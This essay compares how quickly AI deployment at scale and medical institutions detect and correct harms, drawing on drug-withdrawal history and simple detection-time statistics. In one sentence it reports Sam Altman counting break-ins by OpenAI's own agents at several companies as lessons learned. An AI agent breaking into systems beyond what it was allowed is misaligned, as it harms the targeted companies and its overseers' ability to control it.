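# Does deployment at scale find AI errors faster than human institutions find theirs?

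## What counts as discovering an error, and what the two sides claim

Iatrogenic harm is harm caused by a well-meant treatment. In the early 1940s hospitals began giving premature babies large amounts of oxygen to help them breathe, and many of the babies went blind. The Boston eye doctor Theodore Terry described the new kind of blindness in 1942 without knowing its cause. Researchers began to suspect oxygen around 1951, a large American trial confirmed that it was the cause in 1954, and hospitals then cut the dose. By the usual estimate, about 10,000 children had lost their sight.

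AI companies argue that they would find a mistake like that far sooner. Their products have hundreds of millions of users, record much of what happens, and can change overnight. Critics answer that the same features spread a mistake to many people before anyone notices it, and that some mistakes are never noticed. Which side is right depends partly on what "finding" a mistake means.

### How a chatbot reaches people, and how it changes

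A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT uses a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it is given. The model runs on the company's servers, so users get whichever version the company is currently running. Before release, staff run evaluations, which are tests of the model's behaviour that do not rely on real users. Deployment follows, which means making the system available for real use, whether to a few staff or to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, follows a model from contained research through internal and then external deployment to incident response.

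A model can have far fewer early testers than later users. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that about 200 paid testers had used ChatGPT before it went public in November 2022. He says about a billion people now use it each week, about 300 million of whom ask it about health.

Once people are using the system, the company collects telemetry, the data that the system records automatically about its own use and faults. The company can try a change in an A/B test, giving two versions to randomly chosen groups and comparing the results. It can also use a staged rollout, giving the change to a small share of users first, and if something goes wrong, it can do a rollback, returning everyone to the earlier version. These methods rely on what happens inside the product. For example, the log will include that a user asked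 about a mole and then closed the window, but not whether the mole was cancer, which may be in a hospital's records or not recorded at all.

### Five dates and three measures

Any harm of this kind, medical or digital, has five dates worth separating:

- **Release:** the day people first use the treatment or system for real. Clinical trials and paid testing come before it.
- **First harm:** the day someone is first worse off because of it.
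- **First report:** the day someone first tells others that something is wrong, or an automatic alarm first goes off. The report need not name the cause.
- **Cause accepted:** the day someone able to act, such as a regulator, a hospital or the company, agrees that the product is at fault.
- **Fix in effect:** the day the harm stops reaching people. An announcement does not count, and neither does a corrected version that half the users lack.

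Two intervals between these dates can usually be measured. Detection time runs from release to the first report, and correction time runs from the first report to when the fix takes effect. Detection time starts at release because the date of the first harm, though a more natural starting point, is rarely known. It therefore includes the harm's latency, which is the delay between exposure and visible damage. If a harm takes ten years to show, its detection time is at least ten years, however carefully people watch.

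When oxygen treatment harmed premature babies, detecting the harm took a couple of years at most. Correcting the error took about twelve, nearly all of it spent working out the cause. Faster detection would have saved very few of those children, while an earlier trial could have saved most of them. So a claim to find errors quickly may be true but apply to the shorter part of the delay.

The third measure is the number of people harmed before the fix, and a short correction time does not guarantee a small one. Two invented cases:

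- A drug with 10,000 new patients a month harms 1 in 1,000 of them and stays on sale for five years: 600 people harmed.
- A chatbot with 100 million users a week harms 1 in 100,000 of them each week and gets its fix after two weeks: 2,000 people harmed.

The chatbot's maker was 130 times quicker, but its product still harmed more than three times as many people. If a staged rollout had exposed only 1% of users to the fault in those two weeks, about 20 people would have been harmed, though the company might well not have noticed so few cases. Defenders can fairly object that a service with 100 million users also helps more people, and that it compares better when harm is measured per user. But fast correction is supposed to limit the number of people harmed, so the test has to include that number. The number also leaves out severity, since 600 cases of liver failure are worse than 2,000 bad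 recipes.

### The case for learning from release

OpenAI releases its models in steps, watches what happens, makes corrections, and releases again, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Some of the best and earliest evidence for this approach is in OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), in which Miles Brundage and seven colleagues looked back on two years of selling outside developers access to GPT-3, an earlier language model. OpenAI had started with a private beta, tried new uses with a handful of customers, reviewed what developers were building, and held retrospectives after incidents.

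OpenAI had worried most about disinformation campaigns, but it ended up stopping hundreds of people who were misusing its model in a much wider range of ways, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of the model's output, as research had suggested, because past influence operations had relied on long articles. A pilot study then found that such limits had little effect on how often customers broke the rules, and the company came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater risk.

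This is good evidence, but only about misuse. A spammer breaks a written company rule, and the company can build a classifier to detect spam. When a well-meant system gives bad advice to a trusting user, nobody has broken a rule, and neither the user nor the company knows that anything went wrong. Brundage and his colleagues, who recognized this gap, found it hard to classify single outputs reliably and harder still to measure social impact across the whole service. They also asked what kinds of incident they might still be failing to detect.

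Brockman made the general argument in April 2023, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. He wrote that one way to avoid "unspotted prediction errors" is for the technology to have "early and frequent contact with reality". Developers always have some expectation of what a model will do in the world, and a small release tests that expectation while the consequences of being wrong are still small. He suggested releasing successive checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model saved partway through training, instead of rare large upgrades.

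The launch of ChatGPT is a fair example of deployment exposing an error. Brockman told Stratechery that he had not expected people to love GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version, and had seen the launch mainly as a way to get the servers ready for GPT-4. Paid testers had given some signs of demand, but only to people who looked closely. The public's response corrected him almost at once. However, demand is unusually easy to detect from a company's logs.

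By 2025 OpenAI had turned the practice into a doctrine. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasted two views of progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most mental work. If such a system arrives in one jump, developers can learn little about it from today's models and can prepare only by practising caution. If progress is continuous, they can learn from each model how to handle the next, and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The argument depends on progress being continuous, and OpenAI qualified it. It described insights from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones, and it expected that some future models might be too risky for an ordinary release and might go only to trusted users or into controlled settings.

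Sam Altman, the chief executive, has since restated the doctrine several times. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, ranked iterative deployment among the most important things the company had figured out, but added that it was not meant as the only safety strategy. That November, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the New York Times, he described contact with reality as the only known way to make the technology safe, and counted break-ins by OpenAI's own agents at several companies as lessons learned. Katz (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, reports that he also said at the same event that the moment called for more caution.

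Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, quotes Altman as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits. He meant hacks, scams and misuse, and he excluded a serious loss of control. The same trade-off applies to honest mistakes, because if a company learns of a harm through release, some users have to suffer it first.

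### The quarrel over GPT-2

Critics of the doctrine often cite GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Fearing misuse, the company released only a partial version at first and published the full one months later. No wave of abuse followed. In its 2025 post, OpenAI described this caution as out of proportion to the model's power and attributed it to the belief in a sudden jump. Altman now calls the worry "misplaced", though he credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment.

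Brundage had led policy research at OpenAI but had left by then. He had taken part in the GPT-2 decision and rejected this account of it. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reports his reply that the company had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which is essentially iterative deployment. Brundage added that none of this depended on expecting a sudden jump. His larger complaint was about the burden of proof. He thought the post cast concerns as alarmist, so that a company would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before it acted, and would otherwise keep shipping.

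That complaint bears on the five dates. The time between the first report and the day someone able to act accepts the cause depends on how much proof that person demands. A company with excellent telemetry can detect a fault in an hour but leave it unfixed for months if it demands strong evidence of the cause.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the method works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them. Brockman's proposed checkpoints come close to this. Trager doubted that OpenAI's releases do, since a new system could differ significantly from the last one. Brockman himself calls Astra, the 2026 model, "qualitatively more capable" than what came before. Earlier corrections are less useful when a new system differs more from the last.

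Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, is harder to place because he agrees with the practice. He thinks making models available does more good than harm for now. He also thinks OpenAI does it mainly for business reasons, and that the safety case happens to support the same choice at present. His condition is that a company use what it learns partly to decide when to stop, because if it waits for visible damage from an exponentially improving technology, it will respond too late.

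Mowshowitz grants that the harm feared from GPT-2 did not occur. But the critics of 2019 had wanted the full model released openly at once, and the staged release let OpenAI test its fear while it could still switch the model off. He distinguishes closed deployment, where the model stays on the company's servers, from open deployment, where anyone can download it. The company controls the fifth date only in closed deployment, because nobody can roll back a file that thousands of strangers have copied. Any argument for fast correction at scale therefore applies only to closed systems.

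### What the pessimists claim

Their case is often told as one story, but it contains separate claims, and one could fail while the others held.

A company can send a fault to every user within hours, just as fast as it can send a fix. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful behaviour before anyone has fully mitigated it. This claim concerns how many people are harmed before the fix, and it would be wrong if companies reliably caught serious faults that had reached only a small share of users.

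Another worry is that AI errors are correlated. A patient can get a useful second opinion because doctors make different mistakes, but a second copy of the same model will repeat the first one's mistake. In April 2023, the same month as Brockman's argument, Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, urged people to pause and think before building language models into the whole economy. He warned of "a lot of correlated failures", a remark also recorded in Willison (2023). Identical errors have an upside, because one correction repairs every copy, and this is part of why some people think algorithms are easier to fix than humans. But trial and error needs trials that differ. If everyone has the same system, there may be no similar people without it to compare against, which would make a harm harder to notice.

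Another claim is that some errors cause invisible harm, which no one ever reports. The user may not know the advice was wrong, or may even like it. The damage may appear years later, or be of a kind so common that one more case looks like bad luck. More users and more logging do not obviously help, because the logs never contained the information needed to detect the harm. If this claim is right, detection time for such harms is undefined, and estimating how many there are would require evidence from outside the product.

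### Only the errors that someone found have dates

Any comparison between AI and medicine is easy to get wrong because faults that haven't been found have no detection time. Suppose a company releases a model with ten faults. Five come to light within a week, and the other five take ten years. After two years, the average detection time for the known faults would be less than a week. That is correct for the five found so far, but the average for all ten is about five years.

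The same thing happens to drugs, but medicine has kept records for much longer, so a harm that took forty years to find counts against it. ChatGPT has been public for only four years, so no harm from it can yet have a longer detection time than that. A plain comparison of averages will therefore favour the chatbot even if its maker is no better at finding mistakes. One fix is to count, for both, only harms found within four years of release. This removes the unfair advantage but also excludes the slow harms, which are the ones most in dispute.

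Other distortions have the opposite effect. A company that tests well before release catches the easy faults early, and they never enter the record as harms. The remaining faults take longer to detect, so a careful company can look slower than a careless one. Similarly, a regulator that improves its surveillance and starts looking for old harms will find some, which lengthens its average detection time. Differences in disclosure also distort the comparison. Drug companies in most rich countries must pass reports of serious side effects to a regulator, whereas in 2022 OpenAI was still exploring ways to share statistics on its safety incidents.

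Counting releases instead of errors gives a known denominator. The measure is the share of all drugs approved, or all model versions shipped, in a given year for which someone found a serious harm within four years. It still cannot distinguish a safe product from one whose harm nobody has looked for. That requires planting faults on purpose to see how many the monitoring catches, or examining users who never complained.

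## How long medicine takes to notice and withdraw a harmful treatment

The date on which a country withdraws a harmful drug is usually recorded, so withdrawals are the best place to measure how fast medicine corrects itself. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) assembled a far larger collection of withdrawals than anyone had before. They searched the World Health Organization's list of banned and withdrawn products, regulators' websites and the standard reference books on side effects. They found 644 products and excluded herbal and over-the-counter ones, those that companies had dropped for commercial reasons, and a handful of others. For each of the remaining 462, they looked up the year of launch, the year of the first published report of the harm, and the year in which any country first withdrew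 the drug. All but one of the withdrawals fell between 1953 and 2013.

| Interval | All 462 drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 years (2–20) | 4 years (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years (1–15) | 3 years (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years (6–34) | 10 years (3–19) |

Figures are medians, with the range for the middle half of the drugs in brackets. The first two rows do not add up to the third because medians of separate intervals don't sum. The middle column includes remedies that doctors used long before modern regulation, so the right-hand column is the fairer benchmark for a company today.

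The first row is close to detection time and the second to correction time, with two differences. Detection time ends at the first sign that something is wrong, whereas Onakpoya and his colleagues looked for the first report that blamed the drug. Their method would not have counted Terry's 1942 description of the blind babies, and would have waited for a report that suspected oxygen. The first row therefore includes some of the time doctors spend looking for a cause. Also, one country's withdrawal protects only that country. Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in a single country.

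### Reports got faster and withdrawals did not

Reports of harm were published sooner after launch for newer drugs than for older ones. But the time between the first report and withdrawal did not consistently shorten for drugs launched after 1960, and the drugs with the quickest reports were not the ones withdrawn most quickly. Onakpoya and his colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of proving that a drug caused the harm and to regulators acting inconsistently once a report comes in.

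Reporting has probably improved less than it appears to, because the collection ends in 2013 and so leaves out any slower discoveries about recent drugs. This bias should also have shortened the measured wait between report and withdrawal, so the lack of a consistent improvement there is more convincing. However, from 1985 onwards more than 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half for the whole collection. The same bias may explain some of that difference, though perhaps not all.

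The evidence available to regulators helps to explain the wait. In 71% of cases, the best evidence before the withdrawal was a case report, a doctor's account of one patient or a few. Case reports don't compare patients with similar people who did not take the drug, so a company can always reply that the patient would have fallen ill anyway. The share of withdrawals that relied on case reports fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the last group contains only 26 drugs.

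The collection also misses some harms. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) counts 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew 78, and manufacturers stopped selling the other 88, often without giving an exact reason. A company that drops a drug for its side effects can describe the decision as commercial, and the drug is then missing from the safety record.

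### After the first death

*Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) examined 95 drugs that regulators or companies had withdrawn at least partly because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 came off the market within a year of the first report of a suspected death and 12 more within the second year. The other 38, or 47%, stayed on sale for more than two years after that report. The delay had not shortened in 60 years.

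Drugs withdrawn because of overdose deaths took longest, an average of 13 years from first report to withdrawal, compared with 4 years for drugs withdrawn because of deaths at normal doses. Sweden withdrew the sedative phenobarbital in 1985, 56 years after the first report in 1929. Withdrawals can also be reversed. Norway and Sweden withdrew the painkiller metamizole in 1974, 22 years after the first recorded death, but Sweden allowed it again in 1995 and withdrew it a second time in 1999.

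Often nobody followed up the first warning. The same paper cites a check on 63 suspected drug reactions that doctors had described in five medical journals in 1997. Researchers had never evaluated 52 of them in more detail.

Withdrawal is the most severe step, and regulators usually try a warning first. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, followed 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2011 and 2020 on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone had shown that patients lived longer. By April 2025 the agency had taken safety action on 36 of them, with the first action coming a median of 2.2 years after approval. Nearly all the actions were new label warnings, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons.

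The 2.2 years therefore measures how soon doctors got a warning, which is closer to a software company posting a notice about a known fault. Mooghali and colleagues also found that safety actions were more common where companies had to look for problems. When the FDA had told the company to include safety analyses in its follow-up studies, 12 of 13 drugs ended up with a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39 drugs. The numbers are small, and the agency may have asked for those analyses where it already expected trouble.

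### Diethylstilbestrol: a harm that took twenty years to appear

Some harms surface slowly however well people report them. Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors began giving to pregnant women in 1940, on the theory that too little oestrogen caused miscarriages. *DES Timeline*, a chronology by the patient group DES Action, records that the FDA approved the drug for preventing miscarriage in 1947, nine years after a French researcher had reported that it caused breast tumours in male mice.

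A 1953 trial that randomly assigned patients to DES or a placebo showed that DES did not prevent miscarriages. Its use declined, but some doctors kept prescribing it to pregnant women until 1971, according to *DES*, a fact sheet from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Like mother, like daughter, like granddaughter* attributes the neglect of the trial to the popularity of the hormone theory, which the Harvard researchers George and Olive Smith had promoted.

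Between 1966 and 1969 Arthur Herbst, a gynaecologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, treated several young women for a vaginal cancer that the hospital had never recorded in anyone under 50. He and a colleague described seven of them in 1970 without naming a cause. Mothers then told Herbst that they had taken the drug DES while pregnant. To test whether the drug was linked to the cancer, Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971), in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, compared eight patients with 32 healthy women, four for each patient, born in the same hospital within five days of her. They asked every mother about drugs, smoking, X-rays and earlier miscarriages. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the other 32 had.

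The paper appeared in April 1971, and by November the FDA had told doctors to stop prescribing DES in pregnancy. Doctors in Europe kept prescribing it until 1978.

Better reporting could have revealed the harm from diethylstilbestrol (DES) a few years sooner at most, because the cancer usually appeared in the daughters' late teens or early twenties. But if doctors had stopped prescribing DES when the 1953 trial showed that it didn't work, they would have prevented 18 more years of harm without knowing about the cancer. A drug that doesn't work cannot justify any risk, known or unknown. The National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer* estimates that 5 to 10 million Americans, counting mothers and children, were exposed.

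Herbst could spot the cancer from eight patients because it almost never occurred in young women who had not been exposed to DES. DES also caused much more common harms that nobody noticed in the clinic. About 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters developed the cancer. By age 45, 33% of exposed daughters had experienced infertility, compared with 15% of other women, and 53% had delivered a baby prematurely, compared with 18%. The extra cases of infertility outnumber the cancers by about 180 to 1. But infertility has many causes, and no single case could be traced to a pill that someone's mother took. Researchers could measure the effect only by following thousands of exposed women for decades.

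Modern testing can still miss harms that take a long time to appear. European regulators approved ingenol mebutate, a gel for sun-damaged skin, in 2012, and it was withdrawn in 2020 over a higher rate of skin cancer. According to *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (2026), the company had tested it on 1,165 patients before approval, with a maximum reported exposure of three days.

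### Heart-rhythm drugs: a harm that looked like the disease

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who have them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many cardiologists reasoned that a drug that suppressed the extra beats would also prevent the deaths. Two such drugs, flecainide and encainide, reached the American market in 1986 and 1987. Both suppressed the extra beats, and doctors could see the effect on a patient's heart recording.

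The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the reasoning. The researchers first gave 2,309 patients one or more of three drugs to see whether their extra beats subsided. They then randomly assigned the 1,727 patients whose beats did subside to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo, so the comparison covered only patients in whom the treatment was visibly working. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) found that after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on flecainide or encainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated.

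No individual doctor could have worked out that the drugs were increasing deaths. A cardiologist with 20 such patients would have expected one or two deaths in ten months with the drugs and perhaps one without them. Each death would have looked exactly like the sudden death the patient was already at risk of. Heart attacks later caused by the painkiller rofecoxib were hard to recognize as drug effects for much the same reason.

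Having more records had not helped either. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a review of the background to CAST, notes that the companies already had data on more than 3,000 patients, which gave no indication of the danger. The companies had no placebo group for comparison. Doctors knew that flecainide could trigger dangerous heart rhythms. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* dates the first evidence, mainly in patients with existing heart disease, to between 1980 and 1985. But doctors expected these rhythms soon after a patient started the drug, and in CAST the extra deaths continued throughout the trial.

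Better evidence had existed since 1980, when researchers finished a trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, in men who had had heart attacks. Nine men on the drug had died, compared with one on placebo, but the researchers did not publish the results until 1993. Chalmers often cites this case as a reason to publish every well-conducted trial, and in *The true lorcainide story* (2015) he commends the researchers for eventually publishing. Earlier publication might have led someone to run CAST before flecainide went on sale.

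Once the CAST investigators had a comparison, correction took weeks. The FDA and the manufacturers warned doctors in April 1989, and sales of drugs of this type fell by 75%. Doctors still use flecainide for other heart-rhythm problems.

The death toll is still disputed. The journalist Thomas Moore, in his book *Deadly Medicine*, put it at more than 50,000 over two years. *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration approval of flecainide* compared this estimate with national figures and found that deaths from coronary disease kept falling at a steady rate while sales of the drugs rose and fell. A toll as high as Moore's should have shown up in those figures, so his estimate is probably much too high. A few thousand deaths a year could have gone unnoticed among the hundreds of thousands that heart disease was already causing.

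### Thalidomide: cases that nobody put together

Thalidomide's damage appeared quickly and was hard to mistake for something else. The West German company Grünenthal began selling the drug on 1 October 1957, under the name Contergan, as an exceptionally safe sleeping pill that needed no prescription. Pregnant women also took it for nausea. If a woman took it during a period of about two weeks in early pregnancy, it could stop her baby's arms and legs from forming properly. The first known victim, the daughter of a Grünenthal employee, was born on Christmas Day 1956, before the launch.

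The birth defect was so rare that most doctors had never seen it, but each hospital got only one or two affected babies. West Germany had no register of birth defects and no central office to collect reports of suspected drug reactions. Two doctors presented two cases at a paediatricians' meeting in the autumn of 1960, and others then began to describe their own. They did not know the cause. Many mothers did not think a sleeping pill was a medicine worth mentioning, and some had taken it only once.

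In the summer of 1961 Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, began tracing affected families and questioning the mothers. By mid-November enough of them had mentioned Contergan for him to telephone its maker, Grünenthal. He raised his suspicion at a doctors' meeting a few days later, a newspaper printed it, and the company withdrew the drug before the end of the month. In December *The Lancet* printed a letter from William McBride, an Australian obstetrician who had independently reached the same conclusion. Women who had taken the drug before the withdrawal continued to give birth to affected babies until the summer of 1962. Estimates usually put the number of affected children at about 10,000 worldwide.

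Detection took three years from launch, and correction took about one. Most of the delay arose because the evidence was scattered. A dozen cases filed in one place would have raised the alarm long before Lenz did. Governments reached the same conclusion. *Pharmacists' Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia* describes how, after thalidomide, the World Health Organization set up an international programme to monitor drug reactions, and how the Netherlands, Britain and Denmark were the first countries to run spontaneous reporting systems, in which doctors or patients voluntarily report suspected harms.

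### How many reactions go unreported

Spontaneous reporting depends on busy people filling in forms, and most drug reactions go unreported. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions among hospital or general-practice patients. They compared the number found in each study with the number reported to the official system. The median share missing was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

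That range makes it hard to estimate the true number of cases from reports. Ten reports could mean about 60 cases if 82% go unreported, or 500 if 98% do.

Doctors are more likely to skip reporting trivial reactions, but many serious ones go unreported too. Where the studies looked at a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median under-reporting rate was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) cites a Canadian count of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels off in sheets. Canada had 674 cases over six years, and its reporting programme received reports of about 4% of them. Doctors most often say they don't report a reaction because it is already well known, it is too trivial, or they can't be sure the drug caused it. The last reason does the most damage because the system exists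 to collect suspected reactions.

The 94% figure is twenty years old. Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (*Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, 2026) think most such estimates are out of date, because the rules and the volume of reports have changed. German reports per patient rose 2.4-fold between 2012 and 2021. But nearly all the growth came from consumers reporting non-serious reactions, probably because new rules required companies to pass these reports on. Reports of serious reactions stayed flat until 2020 and then dipped. A reporting system can therefore receive far more reports without getting any better at finding dangerous drugs.

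### Two vaccines and the fastest alarms

At its best, medicine has moved much faster than these medians. On 31 August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 unvaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides inside the next and blocks it. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the manufacturer listed the condition on the label and officials asked doctors to watch for it.

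By 7 July 1999 the American vaccine reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield, and in 12 of them the symptoms had begun within a week of a dose. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by then. From the background rate of about 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calculated that 14 to 16 babies would have developed the condition within a week of a dose by coincidence. The 12 reports did not exceed that number, but officials knew that doctors report only a fraction of cases, so coincidence alone should have produced far fewer reports. Early data from a Californian health insurer and from Minnesota also pointed to a higher rate in vaccinated babies.

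On 16 July, ten and a half months after licensing, the CDC advised doctors to stop giving the vaccine until at least November while it investigated. The manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later studies confirmed the link and estimated roughly one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

On 13 April 2021, the FDA and the CDC recommended pausing use of the Janssen COVID-19 vaccine, six weeks after Americans received the first doses. The agencies had six reports of an unusual blood clot in the veins that drain the brain, along with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48 who had fallen ill 6 to 13 days after the injection, and one had died. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses, so the agencies acted on less than one reported case per million doses.

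The pause ended after ten days, on 23 April. By then a wider search had raised the count to 15 cases among about 8 million doses. The agencies let vaccination resume with a warning, though the risk itself remained. In May 2022, with 60 confirmed cases and nine deaths on record, the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take a different one.

Harm from the two vaccines was easier to detect than harm in the slower cases. It appeared within days or weeks, whereas harm from DES took about two decades. The recipients were healthy, so doctors could not blame a blocked bowel or a clot in the brain on an existing illness, as they could with the heart drugs. Reports went to one national system, and clinics knew who had received the vaccine and when, which thalidomide's investigators had to reconstruct from mothers' memories.

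In both cases officials also knew what to look for. They knew from RotaShield's trials which condition to watch for. With Janssen the warning came from Europe, where regulators had spent the previous month investigating the same rare combination of clots and low platelets after the AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses a similar technology. American doctors had been reading about it in the news. An AI company's logs record the moment of exposure more precisely than any clinic does, but they don't show which condition to search for.

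Finally, the agencies acted on a suspicion instead of waiting for proof, and it helped that pausing a vaccine would do little harm in the United States. They paused RotaShield in summer, months before the American rotavirus season, and when they paused a COVID-19 vaccine in April 2021, Americans could get two others. Going without RotaShield was more dangerous in poorer countries, where rotavirus was killing several hundred thousand children a year. The vaccine would almost certainly have prevented far more deaths there than it caused, and replacements did not reach the market until the mid-2000s.

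## Working out how many users it takes to see a harm

RotaShield's trials were so small that, on average, the vaccine would have caused only one extra case of bowel blockage in them. The number of people who use a product limits which of its harms anyone can detect, and that limit is simple to calculate by hand.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose n people try a product and none is harmed. If each person had a probability p of harm, the chance that all n would escape it was (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. A true rate of up to about 3/n is therefore still plausible, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

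If 1,000 testers have no problem, a fault could therefore still harm up to 1 user in 333. If a fault had hurt none of ChatGPT's 200 or so early testers, it could still have hurt up to 1.5% of users, or 15 million of the billion who now use the chatbot each week. The rule also assumes that testers resemble later users and that the harm has had time to appear. The 1,165 patients who tried ingenol mebutate, the skin gel, were enough to put an upper limit of about 1 in 390 on the rate of quick reactions, but not to put any limit on the rate of a cancer that takes years to grow.

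### How long ten reports take

After release, the delay before an alarm depends on four quantities. Let N people use a system each day, each with a probability p of harm that day. The system then harms Np people a day. Only a share r of them report it, so the company receives Npr reports a day. If it raises the alarm after k reports, the wait is:

Detection time = k / (N × p × r) days

During that wait the system harms Np people a day, and multiplying the two cancels both N and p:

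People harmed before the alarm = k / r

In this example, a fault harms 1 user in 100,000 each day, 5% of those harms are reported, which is close to the rate in medicine, and ten reports trigger an alarm.

| | 1 million users a day | 100 million users a day |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed each day | 10 | 1,000 |
| Reports each day | 0.5 | 50 |
| Time to ten reports | 20 days | about 5 hours |
| People harmed by then | 200 | 200 |

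The larger service reaches its alarm 100 times sooner, but by then it has harmed the same number of people, 200. Although they are a far smaller share of its users, the company can reduce the number harmed only by setting the alarm to go off after fewer reports or by getting more victims to report.

Making side effects easier to report can produce many more reports. The Scientist's *How Safe Is Your Medicine Cabinet* describes a Boston hospital system that sent reports to the FDA straight from doctors' electronic notes. The 26 clinicians who tried it had filed no reports in the previous year, but filed 217 in five months. Chatbot users have no such notes to report from, and many never learn that the advice was wrong. At a reporting rate of 0.5%, the same fault harms 2,000 people before reports trigger an alarm.

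Raising the alarm on fewer reports is harder, because people complain for other reasons too. Suppose one user in a million sends an unrelated complaint of the same type each day. The larger service then gets 100 of these a day on top of its 50 genuine reports, and an alarm set at ten would go off every day. The company has to wait until the genuine reports stand out from the random variation in unrelated complaints, which is about the square root of their number. After 36 million user-days it will have 36 unrelated complaints, give or take six, and 18 genuine reports, an excess of three times the usual variation. The larger service reaches 36 million user-days in under nine hours and the smaller one in 36 days, and by then each has harmed 360 people.

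A lack of reports is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If 100 million people use a system and nobody reports a given harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 100 million on the rate of reported harm. If only 5% of cases are reported, the true rate could be 20 times that, or about 1 in 1.7 million. If victims cannot recognize the harm, the reporting rate is close to zero, and a lack of reports is almost no evidence of safety.

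### The cost of a delay

The calculation so far assumes that the harm stops as soon as the alarm goes off. In practice there is a further delay of L days, because the harm takes time to appear or because the company takes time to accept the cause and ship a fix. The system harms another N × p × L people during that delay, and here N does not cancel. With a delay of 180 days, the service with 1 million users harms 1,800 more people and the service with 100 million harms 180,000 more.

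The delay also removes most of the larger service's advantage per user. The small service has now harmed 2,000 people per million users and the large one about 1,802.

The two parts of the total are equal when the delay is as long as the detection time. The small service takes 20 days to detect the harm, so a fix that takes a week adds fairly little. The large one takes five hours, so any longer delay harms more people than the wait for reports did. A company with 100 million users therefore gains very little from faster detection unless it can also act within hours. Many software faults allow a response that fast, but a harm that takes six months to appear does not.

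### Harms that look like ordinary bad luck

Reports help much less when a harm looks like an illness that people already get, as the deaths from the heart-rhythm drugs did. The Institute of Medicine's *Emerging Safety Science* (2008) gives the example of 30 reports of stroke among people taking a drug. Whether 30 is too many depends on how many people took the drug and how many strokes they would have had anyway, and voluntary reports provide neither number. Analysts instead check whether strokes make up a larger share of the reports about that drug than of the reports about all drugs, and look more closely if they do. An AI company's logs show how many people used the system, but not how many had strokes.

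Detecting this kind of harm requires comparing two groups of n people who are alike except that one group uses the product. Let b be the background rate of the harm, and let the product raise it by a fraction d.

1. The comparison group will have about nb cases and the product group about nb(1 + d), an excess of nbd.
2. Each count varies by chance, and the difference between the two varies by about √(2nb).
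3. To catch a real effect four times out of five, with a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no effect, the excess has to be about 2.8 times that variation.
4. Setting nbd equal to 2.8 × √(2nb) and solving for n gives the size of each group:

People needed per group ≈ 16 / (b × d²)

Suppose a chatbot's reassuring answers about symptoms made late cancer diagnoses 10% more common, and that 1 person in 1,000 would get such a diagnosis each year without the chatbot. To detect the increase, a study comparing chatbot users with a comparison group would need 1.6 million person-years in each group (a person-year is one person followed for one year). The comparison group would have about 1,600 late diagnoses and the chatbot group about 1,760. Detecting a 5% increase would require groups four times as large.
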